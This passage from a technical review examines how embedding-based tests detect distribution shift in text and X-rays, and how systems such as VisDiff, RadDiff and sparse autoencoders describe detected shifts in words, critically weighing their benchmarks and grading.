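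A change within a cluster has no effect on these shares. Pimentel, Meister and Cotterell (2022), in *On the Usefulness of Embeddings, Clusters and Strings for Text Generator Evaluation*, express this by splitting the divergence between the full distributions of texts, P and Q, into two parts:

$$\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,Q)=\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)+\sum_k p_k\,\mathrm{KL}(P_k\,\|\,Q_k)$$

Here $P_k$ and $Q_k$ are the distributions of texts inside cluster k. A clustered measure drops the second part, so it can only understate the true difference. Pimentel and colleagues nevertheless found that MAUVE agrees well with human ratings because of the clustering, not the area under the curve. Older divergences computed on the same clusters agreed with the ratings about as well.

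MAUVE needs calibration before it can serve as a shift test. *RankGen* (2022) notes that scores tend to fall as the number of texts grows and are higher for shorter texts. Five runs with the same model and settings gave scores from 0.759 to 0.803. A monitor should therefore compare samples of fixed size and calibrate the score by permutation.

### Where in the text a change occurs

He, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *On the Blind Spots of Model-Based Evaluation Metrics for Text Generation*, inserted errors into 1,000 Wikipedia paragraphs and compared these with 1,000 unaltered ones. They shuffled ten consecutive tokens (words or word fragments) or replaced them with random ones, affecting about 4% of each paragraph of roughly 256 tokens. The table gives the MAUVE scores computed with two encoders.

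| Change | GPT-2 | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.961 | 0.969 |
| Random tokens at the start | 0.949 | 0.037 |
| Random tokens in the middle | 0.898 | 0.100 |
| Random tokens at the end | 0.005 | 0.036 |
| Shuffled tokens at the start | 0.916 | 0.342 |
| Shuffled tokens in the middle | 0.943 | 0.603 |
| Shuffled tokens at the end | 0.020 | 0.242 |

MAUVE represents a text by the vector of its last token. With GPT-2, errors at the end of a text reduced the MAUVE score almost to zero, while errors elsewhere hardly changed it. He and colleagues found that GPT-2 attends mostly to nearby tokens. RoBERTa also attends to important tokens far away, so its last-token vector better reflects the whole paragraph.

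If a monitor uses the last token's embedding and every clinical note ends with the same signature line, the embeddings may contain little about the findings above it. If the clinic then changes the signature, the monitor could raise an alarm although nothing else has changed.

Averaging the vectors of all tokens gives every position equal weight, but it dilutes local changes, just as averaging patch vectors dilutes a small lesion. Averaging also makes the embedding depend on text length. If tokens varied independently, the average over a note twice as long would have half the variance, so an MMD test could detect a shift when only the length of the notes had changed.

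It is less clear which layer to use. Vargas and colleagues used the last hidden layer and did not compare it with earlier ones. Fine-tuning GPT-2 on sentiment alters that layer, but a probe separated the two sets of tweets about as well afterwards (92.3%) as before (91.4%).

### Grammar, word order and length

Pimentel and colleagues altered 2,500 web texts and measured their divergence from 2,500 unaltered ones, using the largest GPT-2 model's vector for the last word of each text. Deleting every "a", "an" and "the" had almost no effect, and the texts without articles were closer to human writing by this measure than GPT-2's own output was. Cutting texts to a third of their length had a larger effect than deleting the articles. Deleting all common function words, or shuffling all the words in each text, made the two collections look completely different.

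In two studies, language-model embeddings seemed to retain more about whether a text stays on one subject than about the order of its sentences. When Pimentel and colleagues swapped the first halves of different texts, which put two unrelated subjects into one text, the divergence rose. When He and colleagues reordered the sentences within each paragraph, which kept the subject the same, MAUVE did not detect the growing disorder with either GPT-2 or RoBERTa.

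MAUVE did detect reordered sentences when computed with a third encoder, ELECTRA. The score also fell sharply when articles or prepositions were missing. ELECTRA was trained to detect words that another network had replaced, which may explain its sensitivity to small errors. This sensitivity could help in monitoring for garbled or badly transcribed text, but it might trigger alarms over trivial differences in grammar when the aim is to detect changes of subject.

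Whether clusters separate texts by topic depends on the data used to form them. When Pimentel and colleagues formed clusters on general web text, the clusters predicted a text's sentiment fairly well but not its topic or author. Clusters predicted topic and author only when they were formed on texts that varied in those respects. A monitor that keeps its old clusters when new topics arrive may therefore miss part of the change.

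### Negation and capital letters

Changing one word can reverse the meaning of a clinical note. If "no chest pain" becomes more common and "chest pain" less common, an encoder that places the two phrases close together leaves little change for the test to detect. *Sentence Smith* (2025) made controlled changes to sentences and found that reversing a statement's polarity caused errors in the embedding models in 29% of cases. *Finding Meaning in Embeddings* (2026) compared inserted words that negate a sentence with ones that preserve its meaning. Some models could not distinguish between the two, and some models' embeddings depended strongly on where in the sentence the words were inserted.

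Training can reduce this weakness. *When Claims Evolve* (2025) tested whether encoders still retrieve the right fact-check after someone has edited a claim. Negation had a large effect on the embeddings of Sentence-T5. The model was trained on pairs of sentences that imply or contradict each other, and the paper suggests that negation had this effect because the training pushed contradictory sentences apart. This sensitivity is a drawback for search, but a shift monitor needs it. A version of Sentence-T5 also ranks highly on the tests in *Sentence Smith*.

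Whether an embedding reflects capitalization depends on the model's tokenizer. In *When Claims Evolve*, changing the case of text caused significant performance losses with case-sensitive models such as all-distilroberta-v1, and little or none with case-insensitive ones. The smaller BERT in Amazon's comparison, bert-base-uncased, converts all text to lower case before embedding it, so a monitor that used it could not detect a software update that put every message in capitals.

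Cleaning the text can also hide a shift. Vargas and colleagues replaced every username and web address with a placeholder, which is common practice for tweets. A monitor that does this can't detect a change in which sites people link to.

### Encoders that treat paraphrases alike

Sentence encoders learn to place related texts, such as a sentence and its paraphrase, close together. This teaches them to disregard wording and sentence structure, just as contrastive training on altered copies of a photograph teaches image encoders to disregard the alterations.

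This is useful if only the meaning matters. In *DetAIL*, Madaan, Manjunatha and colleagues (2022) describe their main technical difficulty as telling drifted text from rephrased text. Their tool, which IBM built into a commercial monitoring product, scores individual texts. With insurance reviews as the reference data, it recognised other kinds of text with 82 to 99% accuracy using a sentence encoder and 58 to 70% using averaged word vectors. The sentence encoder was paired with a more elaborate model of the reference data, which may explain part of the difference.

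Rephrasing can still harm the monitored model. Suppose a classifier learned to mark messages as urgent when they contain "asap", and customers start writing "as soon as possible" instead. The classifier starts to miss urgent messages, but a good sentence encoder gives almost the same embeddings because the meaning hasn't changed. Counting how often each word appears would reveal the change.

More capable encoders could make rewording harder to detect. In *When Claims Evolve*, embeddings derived from large language models, such as SFR-Embedding-Mistral, were the most robust to edited claims. This robustness helps a search engine find the same documents when a query is reworded, but it may reduce a monitor's power to detect such changes. The paper did not run any shift tests.

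To detect shifts in both meaning and wording, an operator could run a sentence encoder alongside simple statistics on length, vocabulary and punctuation, correcting for the extra tests.

### Prompts sent to chatbots

Recent work has moved from reviews and tweets to the text that people exchange with AI systems. *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance* (Seegmiller and Preum, 2026) uses WildChat, a public collection of about a million real requests to OpenAI models between April 2023 and May 2024. It compares English prompts from different periods, user groups and places, with 1,000 prompts in each sample. The average MAUVE score was 0.54 between earlier and later prompts, and 0.05 between places such as California and Tokyo. Of the measures tested, MAUVE best distinguished these shifts from random splits of the data.

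To measure the effect on performance, they fine-tuned three language models of 7 to 14 billion parameters on prompts from one setting and tested them in another. GPT-4o compared each model's answers with those of a copy fine-tuned on prompts from the test setting and judged which were better. Over 192 combinations of settings, the model fine-tuned on the other setting lost 73% of comparisons on average, and 88% when the two settings were different groups of users.

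The 73% figure is the share of contests lost, although the paper describes it as an average loss in performance. Two equally good models that never tied would each lose 50%, and a model can lose most contests by small margins. The figure also shows how much a developer could gain from matching training data, rather than how much a deployed model has deteriorated. The results over time are more relevant to monitoring, because both the shift and the losses grew as the time between training and use increased.

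The very low scores between places may not reflect geography, because a few people who send hundreds of similar prompts could dominate a city's sample. Seegmiller and Preum treat each internet address as a user, and a permutation test that keeps each user's prompts together when shuffling would show whether the difference goes beyond a few heavy users. MAUVE is also sensitive to length, so a low score could mean that people in two places ask about different things or just that they write prompts of different lengths.

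Privacy rules often prevent companies from inspecting such prompts. *Privacy-Preserving Data Drift Detection and Recovery for Large-Scale LLM Applications* (2026) presents a system that replaces each query with a structured description and looks for drift in the descriptions, using a score calibrated by permutation. The system runs in a product with hundreds of millions of users. Some features of the descriptions carry information about user satisfaction, which embeddings would not reveal without further analysis. But a description with fixed fields can show a change only if one of the fields covers it.

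### Notes drafted by an AI scribe

Zhou and colleagues applied their betting-based monitor to an AI scribe, software that drafts clinical notes, at the University of California, San Francisco. The vendor updated the scribe's model for rheumatology in February 2026 without disclosing what had changed. They embedded the clinicians' edits rather than the drafts or the finished notes. The edits were represented as a list of the words deleted, inserted or replaced, with three words of context on each side. The encoder was from MiniLM, the family of small sentence encoders that Amazon had tested.

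To form its hypothesis about the change, the monitor estimates when one might have begun and trains a classifier to separate embeddings before and after that point. If r is the classifier's score for the next edit minus its average score for 30 calibration edits, the accumulated evidence M changes as

$$M_t=(1+M_{t-1})(1+0.5\,r_t)$$

Suppose the classifier gives new edits a score of 0.7 and the calibration edits 0.4. Each new edit multiplies the evidence by 1.15, and M passes 300 after 27 edits. Without a change, r averages about zero and M grows by an average of about one per edit. If the calibration set is large enough, an alarm threshold of 300 therefore gives an average of about 300 edits or more before a false alarm.

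The adaptive monitors detected the update much faster than monitors with a fixed measure, such as the distance from the average calibration embedding. The embedding monitor was among the fastest, probably because the update changed the drafts' overall structure and length. After the update, clinicians deleted unnecessary material less often, and many rheumatologists reported better-organised notes. The alarm was therefore a sign of improvement, although it could equally have come from clinicians no longer checking the drafts carefully, which would also reduce deletions.

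The evidence comes from one update in one department, and the simulated streams all drew on the same 300 notes from before the update and 190 from after it.

The embedding monitor had less of an advantage when the change was narrow. When Zhou and colleagues raised the share of restaurant reviews that mention ambience from 52% to 88%, a monitor that asked a language model yes-or-no questions detected the change sooner than the embedding monitor did. Even a fixed monitor designed for this change was slow. It measured movement along the line between the embeddings of two descriptions, one of a typical review and one of a review that comments on ambience. Real reviews evidently moved in a somewhat different direction, so knowing the topic of a shift in advance is not enough to detect it quickly in an embedding space.

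## Describing a detected shift in words

A shift test produces a p-value or a distance, which doesn't show whether new X-rays differ from old ones because the patients are sicker or because the scanner changed. A person can compare the two sets to find out, but reading hundreds of X-rays takes a long time. Several methods now describe the difference automatically. Most of them use one model to propose differences from a small sample of each set, and another to check each proposal on much more of the data.

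### Propose, then check

Zhong, Snell and colleagues (2022) introduced the method for text in *Describing Differences between Text Distributions with Natural Language*. They gave GPT-3 five texts from each of two collections and asked how the second group differed from the first. Five texts can't represent a whole collection, so they repeated this with different samples until they had 60 candidate descriptions. For each candidate description, a question-answering model then judged which text in a random pair, one from each collection, fitted it better. A candidate's score is the share of 400 pairs in which the text from the second collection fitted better, so a useless description scores about 50%.

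If the two collections overlap heavily, a random sample may contain few texts that show the difference. The researchers therefore trained a classifier to tell the collections apart and drew some of the samples from the texts it classified most confidently. A classifier two-sample test trains the same kind of classifier, so a monitor that runs the test could reuse its classifier to choose examples.

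The system was tested on 54 pairs of collections with known differences, and it succeeded on a pair if any of its top five descriptions came close to one written by a person. A 13-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 succeeded on 7% of pairs by itself, and on 61% after fine-tuning and with the checking step. The 175-billion-parameter version reached 76%.

Two collections usually differ in many ways, and the most obvious difference may be irrelevant. Zhong, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Goal Driven Discovery of Distributional Differences via Language Descriptions*, added a goal to the prompt, such as comparing the side effects of two drugs. They tested the system on 300 synthetic pairs of collections in which a distracting difference, such as language, was more obvious than the relevant one, such as topic. With GPT-4 as the proposer, the system named the relevant difference in 27% of pairs.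 This fell to 15% without the goal, 8% without the checking step and 5% without either. A hospital could use a goal to ask only about image quality, for example.

### From text to images

CLIP can check a description against an image because it embeds images and text in the same space. *GSCLIP* (Zhu, Liang and Zou, 2022) uses this to explain differences between two sets of photographs. It generates candidate descriptions by filling in templates or by having the language model GPT-2 complete phrases such as "a photo of a cat that". For each candidate, it takes the difference between the embeddings of the description and its negation, for example "a photo of a cat with grass" and "a photo of a cat without grass". It then measures how far each image's embedding extends along that direction and compares the two sets with a t-test.

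GSCLIP ranked a correct sentence first for 30% of pairs of image sets and in the top five for 63%, choosing from an average of 66 template sentences. A sentence counted as correct if it contained the label of either set, so these figures don't measure whether GSCLIP could identify, for example, which set had more grass. The candidate sentences also come from labels and common phrases rather than from the images being compared, so GSCLIP can easily miss an unexpected difference.

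VisDiff, which Dunlap, Zhang and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Describing Differences in Image Sets with Natural Language*, bases its proposals on the images. The captioning model BLIP-2 describes 20 random images from each set, and GPT-4 proposes differences after reading the captions. CLIP then scores each proposal y on all the images:

$$s_y=\frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{x\in A}v(x,y)-\frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{x\in B}v(x,y)$$

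Here v(x, y) is the cosine similarity between the embeddings of image x and description y. A description's score is its average similarity to the images in set A minus its average similarity to those in set B. The following example uses invented numbers, with four new X-rays as set A and four old ones as set B.

| Description | Similarity, new X-rays | Similarity, old X-rays | s |
|---|---|---|---|
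| "Pleural effusion" | 0.30, 0.28, 0.26, 0.24 (mean 0.27) | 0.25, 0.22, 0.21, 0.20 (mean 0.22) | 0.05 |
| "Chest X-ray" | 0.33, 0.32, 0.32, 0.31 (mean 0.32) | 0.33, 0.32, 0.32, 0.31 (mean 0.32) | 0 |

"Chest X-ray" fits every image better than "pleural effusion" does, but it ranks lower because it doesn't distinguish the sets. Similarities can vary more for some descriptions than for others, so VisDiff's final version ranks proposals by AUROC instead. In the example, there are 16 possible pairs of one new and one old X-ray, and the new one is more similar to "pleural effusion" in 15 of them, which gives an AUROC of 0.94.

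Dunlap and colleagues tested VisDiff on 187 pairs of image sets with known differences. On the 50 hardest pairs, such as people practising yoga versus people meditating in the mountains, its top answer scored 61% and the best of its top five scored 80%.

### What the ranker can't rank

If all embeddings have length 1, cosine similarity is a dot product, and the score simplifies to

$$s_y=(\mu_A-\mu_B)^\top t_y$$

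where μ is the average image embedding of each set and $t_y$ is the embedding of the description. The score therefore measures how much of the movement in the average embedding lies in the direction of the description. If the encoder ignores a change, or loses a small lesion in a whole-image embedding, even the correct description scores zero. The same happens if the embeddings spread out while their average stays the same, although an MMD test could detect that change.

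The encoder used to detect the shift may also differ from the one used to rank the descriptions. RAD-DINO was trained only on images and can't embed text, so a hospital that monitors X-rays with it needs a second encoder for the ranking. The second encoder's embeddings may not reflect the change detected with RAD-DINO. The hospital can check this by running the shift test again on the second encoder's image embeddings. If that test detects no shift, there is little reason to trust the top-ranked description.

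### Describing differences between chest X-rays

*RadDiff* (Shen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) adapts VisDiff to chest X-rays and introduces a benchmark to test the result. GPT-4o suggested 150 pairs of conditions, such as a moderate pleural effusion and no effusion. Radiologists kept 57 and rated 23 of them easy, 21 medium and 13 hard. Shen and colleagues then used the text of radiologists' reports to sort X-rays from MIMIC-CXR into these pairs. A language model grades each answer, giving one point for a match and half a point for a partial match.

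VisDiff's top answers scored 1 point out of 57 (1.75%), while RadDiff's scored 27 (47.37%). The table shows the scores as Shen and colleagues added components one at a time.

| Version | All pairs | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VisDiff | 1.8% | 4.3% | 0% | 0% |
| + captions from CheXagent | 9.6% | 17.4% | 2.4% | 7.7% |
| + ranking by CheXzero | 28.9% | 41.3% | 28.6% | 7.7% |
| + prompts written for radiology | 29.8% | 32.6% | 40.5% | 7.7% |
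| + images as well as captions | 33.3% | 45.7% | 40.5% | 0% |
| + further rounds, using the top 5 proposals | 43.9% | 58.7% | 45.2% | 15.4% |
| Further rounds, using the top 10 instead | 45.6% | 50.0% | 57.1% | 19.2% |
| + visual search (RadDiff) | 47.4% | 60.9% | 47.6% | 23.1% |

Replacing the two general models with chest X-ray models accounts for 27 of the 46 percentage points that RadDiff gained, or about 60%. The replacements are CheXagent, a vision-language model, and CheXzero, a CLIP-type encoder. The components might have contributed different amounts if they had been added in another order.

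The largest single gain, 19 points, came from changing only the ranker. With CheXagent's captions, the full list of proposals contained a correct answer for about 78% of pairs whichever ranker was used, but general CLIP usually failed to rank a correct answer first. Roschewitz and colleagues, by contrast, found that a general encoder detected shifts in medical images about as well as medical encoders did. Detecting a shift requires only that the embeddings differ, whereas ranking descriptions also requires the encoder to connect the difference to words such as "atelectasis".

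In further rounds, the proposer receives the best-scoring differences from the previous round and tries to improve them. This raised the score by 10.5 points with the top five proposals. In visual search, the proposer draws a box around the region that supports each difference, then receives enlarged crops of those regions. The evidence for this step is weak. Visual search added one point out of 57 over the version that used the top ten, and the score on medium pairs fell from 12 points to 10.

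RadDiff scored three points out of 13 (23.08%) on the hard pairs. Some of the differences in these pairs are small, such as a lung nodule or a displaced rib fracture, so whole-image embeddings may hardly reflect them. Others are impossible to see in a single X-ray. For example, one pair contrasts stable consolidation with worsening consolidation, which a radiologist would judge by comparing the image with an earlier one.

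When Shen and colleagues replaced the generated captions with radiologists' reports and used several rounds, the overall score rose only slightly, to 50.9%, but the score on the hard pairs rose more, to 42.3%. They conclude from the overall score that generated captions are good enough for this task. The result on the hard pairs suggests otherwise, but the benchmark used the same reports to sort the images, so the reports probably contained much of the wording of the correct answers.

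An incorrect description can also sound convincing. In one pair of image sets, the true difference was a dense consolidation in the right upper lobe. After several rounds, RadDiff's descriptions included extensive opacities in both lungs, fluid in the lungs and large pleural effusions, but none mentioned the right upper lobe. A radiologist who relied on them would look for more widespread disease than the one that distinguished the sets.

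### Race and the circumstances of an X-ray

Classifiers can identify patients' race from chest X-rays, although clinicians can't. To investigate how, Shen and colleagues trained a classifier on 15,000 X-rays, with equal numbers from White, Asian and Black patients. It reached about 75% accuracy. They then used RadDiff to compare the X-rays it most confidently labelled White with those it most confidently labelled Asian.

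The descriptions of the White group mentioned implanted ports, breathing tubes and abnormalities such as a large hiatal hernia. Seven of the top ten descriptions of the Asian group emphasised normal findings, while none of the White group's did. Shen and colleagues conclude that the classifier distinguishes the groups by acquisition-related differences that accompany race, rather than by anatomy. They connect this to Lotter's earlier finding that acquisition parameters influence how AI recognises race in chest X-rays.

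RadDiff's descriptions support this conclusion only indirectly. Ports and breathing tubes reflect treatment, and none of the listed descriptions mentions exposure, scanner model or the direction of the X-ray beam. The groups may also have differed in age or illness. Shen and colleagues balanced age and gender when they compared pneumonia patients who died with those who survived, but they don't report doing so when they compared racial groups. The larger number of normal findings in the Asian group doesn't show that the classifier or anyone else missed disease, because there are no correct diagnoses to check against.

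A stronger test would compare patients of similar age and health, or hide the tubes and ports and check whether the classifier's accuracy falls. For text, *Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates* (2026) presents a method that accounts for known attributes when selecting differences to describe. A hospital could use the same idea to look for changes among patients of the same age.

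### Impure and sparse differences

Almost every image in these benchmarks has the feature that defines its set, but in practice, a new scanner might produce only a tenth of the new images. Truetsch, Hauser and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Autonomous Driving Datasets by Describing Differences between Image Subsets*, measured how accuracy changes as the difference becomes rarer. Their benchmark, AD-Diff Bench, consists of images of pedestrians, vehicles and other objects on roads. A street scene contains many objects, so they crop each object with some of its surroundings and usually compare objects of the same class.

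They distinguish between two ways in which sets can be less clean. Impure sets have exchanged some of their images with each other, so the feature is common in both. Sparse sets contain many additional images that fit neither description, so the feature is rare even in the set that has it. Dunlap and colleagues had already tested impure sets. Truetsch and colleagues added sparse ones, diluting a set of $n_S$ images with $n_D$ others to a concentration of

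$$c=\frac{n_S}{n_S+n_D}$$

The table shows how often a feature would appear if the original sets were perfectly clean.

| Condition | Images with the feature, target set | Images with the feature, reference set |
|---|---|---|
| Purity 0.4 | 70% | 30% |
| Concentration 0.4 | 40% | 0% |
| Purity 0.01 | 50.5% | 49.5% |
| Concentration 0.01 | 1% | 0% |

Accuracy was fairly stable down to a purity or concentration of about 0.5, then fell quickly. None of the methods could reliably describe differences at very low concentrations. VisDiff did somewhat better with impure sets in its own tests on general photographs, where reducing purity to 0.4 lowered the top answer's score only from 63% to 49%.

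Truetsch and colleagues use ambulances to illustrate the problem. Ambulances make up 42 of the 784,444 vehicles in one driving dataset, and the proposer receives 20 images from each set in each of three rounds. A random sample of 60 vehicles has about a 0.3% chance of including an ambulance, and raising that chance to 95% would take about 56,000 vehicles. The ranker uses the full sets, but it can only rank descriptions that the proposer has produced.

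Even if the proposer mentioned ambulances, the description would rank low. Suppose a description has an AUROC of a on clean sets, and the added images resemble the reference set. The AUROC then falls to 0.5 + c(a − 0.5), where c is the concentration of differing images, so at a concentration of 1% even a perfect description scores 0.505. Choosing the proposer's examples with a classifier, as in the 2022 work on text, might help with rare differences. Truetsch and colleagues chose them at random, so their benchmark doesn't measure how much a classifier would help.

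They also tested a method without a separate ranker, in which one model sees 100 images from each set, then proposes and ranks the differences itself. Its accuracy fell faster as the sets became sparser. At a purity of zero, when the two sets were completely mixed and no longer differed, it still named the original difference 35% of the time. Truetsch and colleagues suggest that it recognised two kinds of image within the mixture. After a false alarm, this method could therefore produce a plausible description of a shift that hadn't happened.

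A more realistic example used the method with a ranker to compare pedestrians in Singapore and Boston. Five of the top eight descriptions concerned construction work, such as "people wearing work vests". The lower-ranked descriptions had an AUROC of only about 0.54, as expected, since most pedestrians in both cities aren't construction workers. Truetsch and colleagues report validating all eight descriptions with image annotations or outside statistics. Some of this evidence is indirect, such as the two cities' average temperatures, which they used to support "people wearing t-shirts".

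### Sparse autoencoders

Another approach compares texts on a fixed list of concepts, so it doesn't depend on a proposer noticing the difference in a small sample. The list comes from a sparse autoencoder, a network that turns an embedding x into a longer vector a and then reconstructs x from it:

$$a=\sigma(W_{\text{enc}}x+b_{\text{enc}}),\qquad \hat{x}=W_{\text{dec}}a+b_{\text{dec}}$$

Training rewards accurate reconstruction but penalises using many entries of a at once, so only a few are active for any input. As a result, each entry, called a feature, tends to correspond to one recognisable concept, such as mentions of dogs. A language model names each feature based on examples of texts that activate it and texts that don't.

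Movva and colleagues (2025) trained such a network on text embeddings, selected the features that best predicted a target, and had a language model describe them. If the target is whether a text is old or new, the descriptions show what has changed. *Position* (2025), a paper on sparse autoencoders, reports that these descriptions were better than those obtained from topic models, from prompting a language model, or from selecting among the original embedding dimensions.

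In *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2025) used a sparse autoencoder with 65,536 features, trained on the internal vectors of Llama 3.3 70B. To compare two collections, they calculated the share of documents in each collection where a given feature was active, then subtracted one share from the other. If a feature for clarifying questions is active in 10% of old chatbot replies and 30% of new ones, the difference is 20 percentage points.

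The method was tested on film descriptions of different genres and on chatbot answers in different tones. GPT-5 rated how closely the top five features matched the known differences, with average scores of 0.75 and 0.8 out of 1. In another comparison, the method found that Grok-4 clarified ambiguities 20 percentage points more often than nine other chatbots.

Methods that relied entirely on a language model cost two to eight times as much as those using sparse autoencoder features. The features can also be reused, so a company that monitors messages every month would need to process only the new messages.

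However, a fixed list can't reveal a concept that isn't on it. Jiang and colleagues had labels for only 61,521 features, possibly because Goodfire, which supplied the autoencoder, had removed many related to harmful content. A monitor built on this version could miss an increase in harmful requests. Labels can also be wrong, so Jiang and colleagues wrote new ones for the top 200 features before comparing chatbots.

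### Descriptions that arise by chance

If two sets don't differ, testing 60 descriptions at the 5% level will yield three false discoveries on average, and testing 65,536 features will yield about 3,300. GSCLIP and VisDiff both apply a 5% threshold to each description separately. Chance differences can also appear alongside a real shift.

One remedy is to propose descriptions on part of the data and test them on the rest. The 2023 system proposes and filters descriptions on half of each collection, using a language model to judge whether each description fits a text. It produced 3,296 descriptions across 675 pairs of collections. The researchers chose 21 and had crowdworkers judge each one on fewer than 200 held-out texts. After a Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which limited the expected share of false discoveries to 10%, 13 of the 21 passed, although all 21 had passed an earlier filter at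 p < 0.001.

This isn't an estimate of how many of the 3,296 are true, because Zhong and colleagues chose relevant descriptions that seemed likely to pass. The held-out test also produced smaller differences. According to the language model, reviews of a low-cost airline mentioned a lack of legroom 38 percentage points more often than reviews of its parent company, but the crowdworkers' judgments gave a difference of 16 points. The filter favours descriptions whose differences happen to be large in the first half of the data, and the language model may also have judged the texts differently from people.

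*Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data* (Carlson, 2025) presents a stricter procedure for sparse autoencoder features. It tests every feature and limits the probability of making k or more false discoveries, where the researcher chooses k. The limit holds in large samples even when there are far more features than texts. A language model then describes the selected features. Because a description can be wrong even when its feature really has become more common, a separate test on held-out texts measures how well each description matches its feature. Carlson notes that ready-made descriptions are usually poor for data unlike the autoencoder's training data.

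A hospital that uses a proposer and a ranker could instead calibrate the entire procedure with a permutation test. For each random split of the X-rays, it would generate new descriptions and record the highest score. If the real top score is higher than all those from 19 random splits, the p-value is 1/20, regardless of how many descriptions the system tried. This takes a lot of computation because the proposer has to run again for every split.

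### Who grades the answers

Most of the accuracy figures for image sets depend on a language model deciding whether an answer matches the correct one. Dunlap and colleagues found a correlation of 0.80 between GPT-4's grades and the average grades of four people on 200 descriptions. Truetsch and colleagues' grader, gpt-oss-120b, gave the same score as a person for 80.3% of more than 1,000 descriptions, though these came from VisDiff's general photographs rather than road scenes.

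Shen and colleagues cite earlier evidence that language models grade much as people do, but they report no comparison of their own grader with radiologists. GPT-4.1-nano both proposes the differences and grades them, so some of the same errors may affect both steps. The grading prompt counts "left lung consolidation" as a full match for "left-sided opacity", although an opacity can have other causes, such as fluid around the lung.

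If a person disagreed with one grade in five, about 11 of RadDiff's 57 grades would change. That many changes couldn't explain the improvement from 1.75% to 47.37%, but they could easily account for the single point gained from visual search. Radiologists could settle this by grading a random sample of answers without knowing which version produced them.

Expert review is also necessary when nobody knows the correct answer. Zhong and colleagues point out that crowdworkers can't reliably judge descriptions that require medical training. Radiologists confirmed that RadDiff's findings in its applications were meaningful and clinically consistent, but a language model can generate plausible differences between older and younger patients without any images. A more informative test would be to show radiologists X-rays in random order, without revealing which set each came from, and have them mark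 whether each fits the description.

Even experts may interpret the same description differently. Zhong and colleagues note that people from different backgrounds disagree about which sentences are offensive. Reviewers could likewise disagree about what counts as "mild cardiomegaly" unless they first agree on a measurement of heart size.

### Whether the described difference causes errors

A description of a shift can be true but unrelated to a model's errors. Changing only the described feature can test whether it causes them. When Zhong and colleagues compared spam with ordinary text messages, their system reported that the spam had more hyperlinks. They then gave ten of their own work messages containing web addresses to a spam classifier that was 99% accurate on familiar data. The classifier labelled all ten as spam, but none after the researchers removed the addresses, so the addresses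 caused the errors, at least in those messages.

Images are harder to edit than text, but researchers can compare a model's performance on images with and without a given feature. VisDiff's output suggested that two ImageNet classifiers made more errors on photographs of people interacting with objects. To test this, Dunlap and colleagues used an object detector to find images with people and measured both classifiers' accuracy.

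| Classifier | Images with people | Images without people |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 67.2% | 70.0% |
| ResNet-101 | 68.8% | 72.3% |

These figures also limit how much of a performance loss the feature can explain. If accuracy within each group stays the same, then

$$\text{change in accuracy}=\text{change in the feature's share}\times\text{difference in accuracy between the groups}$$

Dunlap and colleagues also compared ImageNet with ImageNetV2, a later collection on which ImageNet classifiers are 11 to 14 percentage points less accurate. The top description of the newer images was "photos taken from Instagram", and images of some kinds of object included more people than before. Even if the share of images with people had risen from zero to 100%, the formula gives a loss of at most 3.5 points in accuracy, so most of the decline must have another cause. Dunlap and colleagues suggest that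 Instagram-style photographs contributed, but they didn't measure accuracy on those photographs separately.

A hospital can use the same formula before it has labels for its new X-rays. Suppose a description indicates that portable X-rays have become more common, and a count shows that their share has risen from 30% to 50%. If the classifier was 10 points less accurate on portable X-rays than on others in the reference set, its accuracy is expected to drop by two points. This estimate would be too low if the new portable machines produce worse images than the old ones, so the hospital should label some of the new portable X-rays first.
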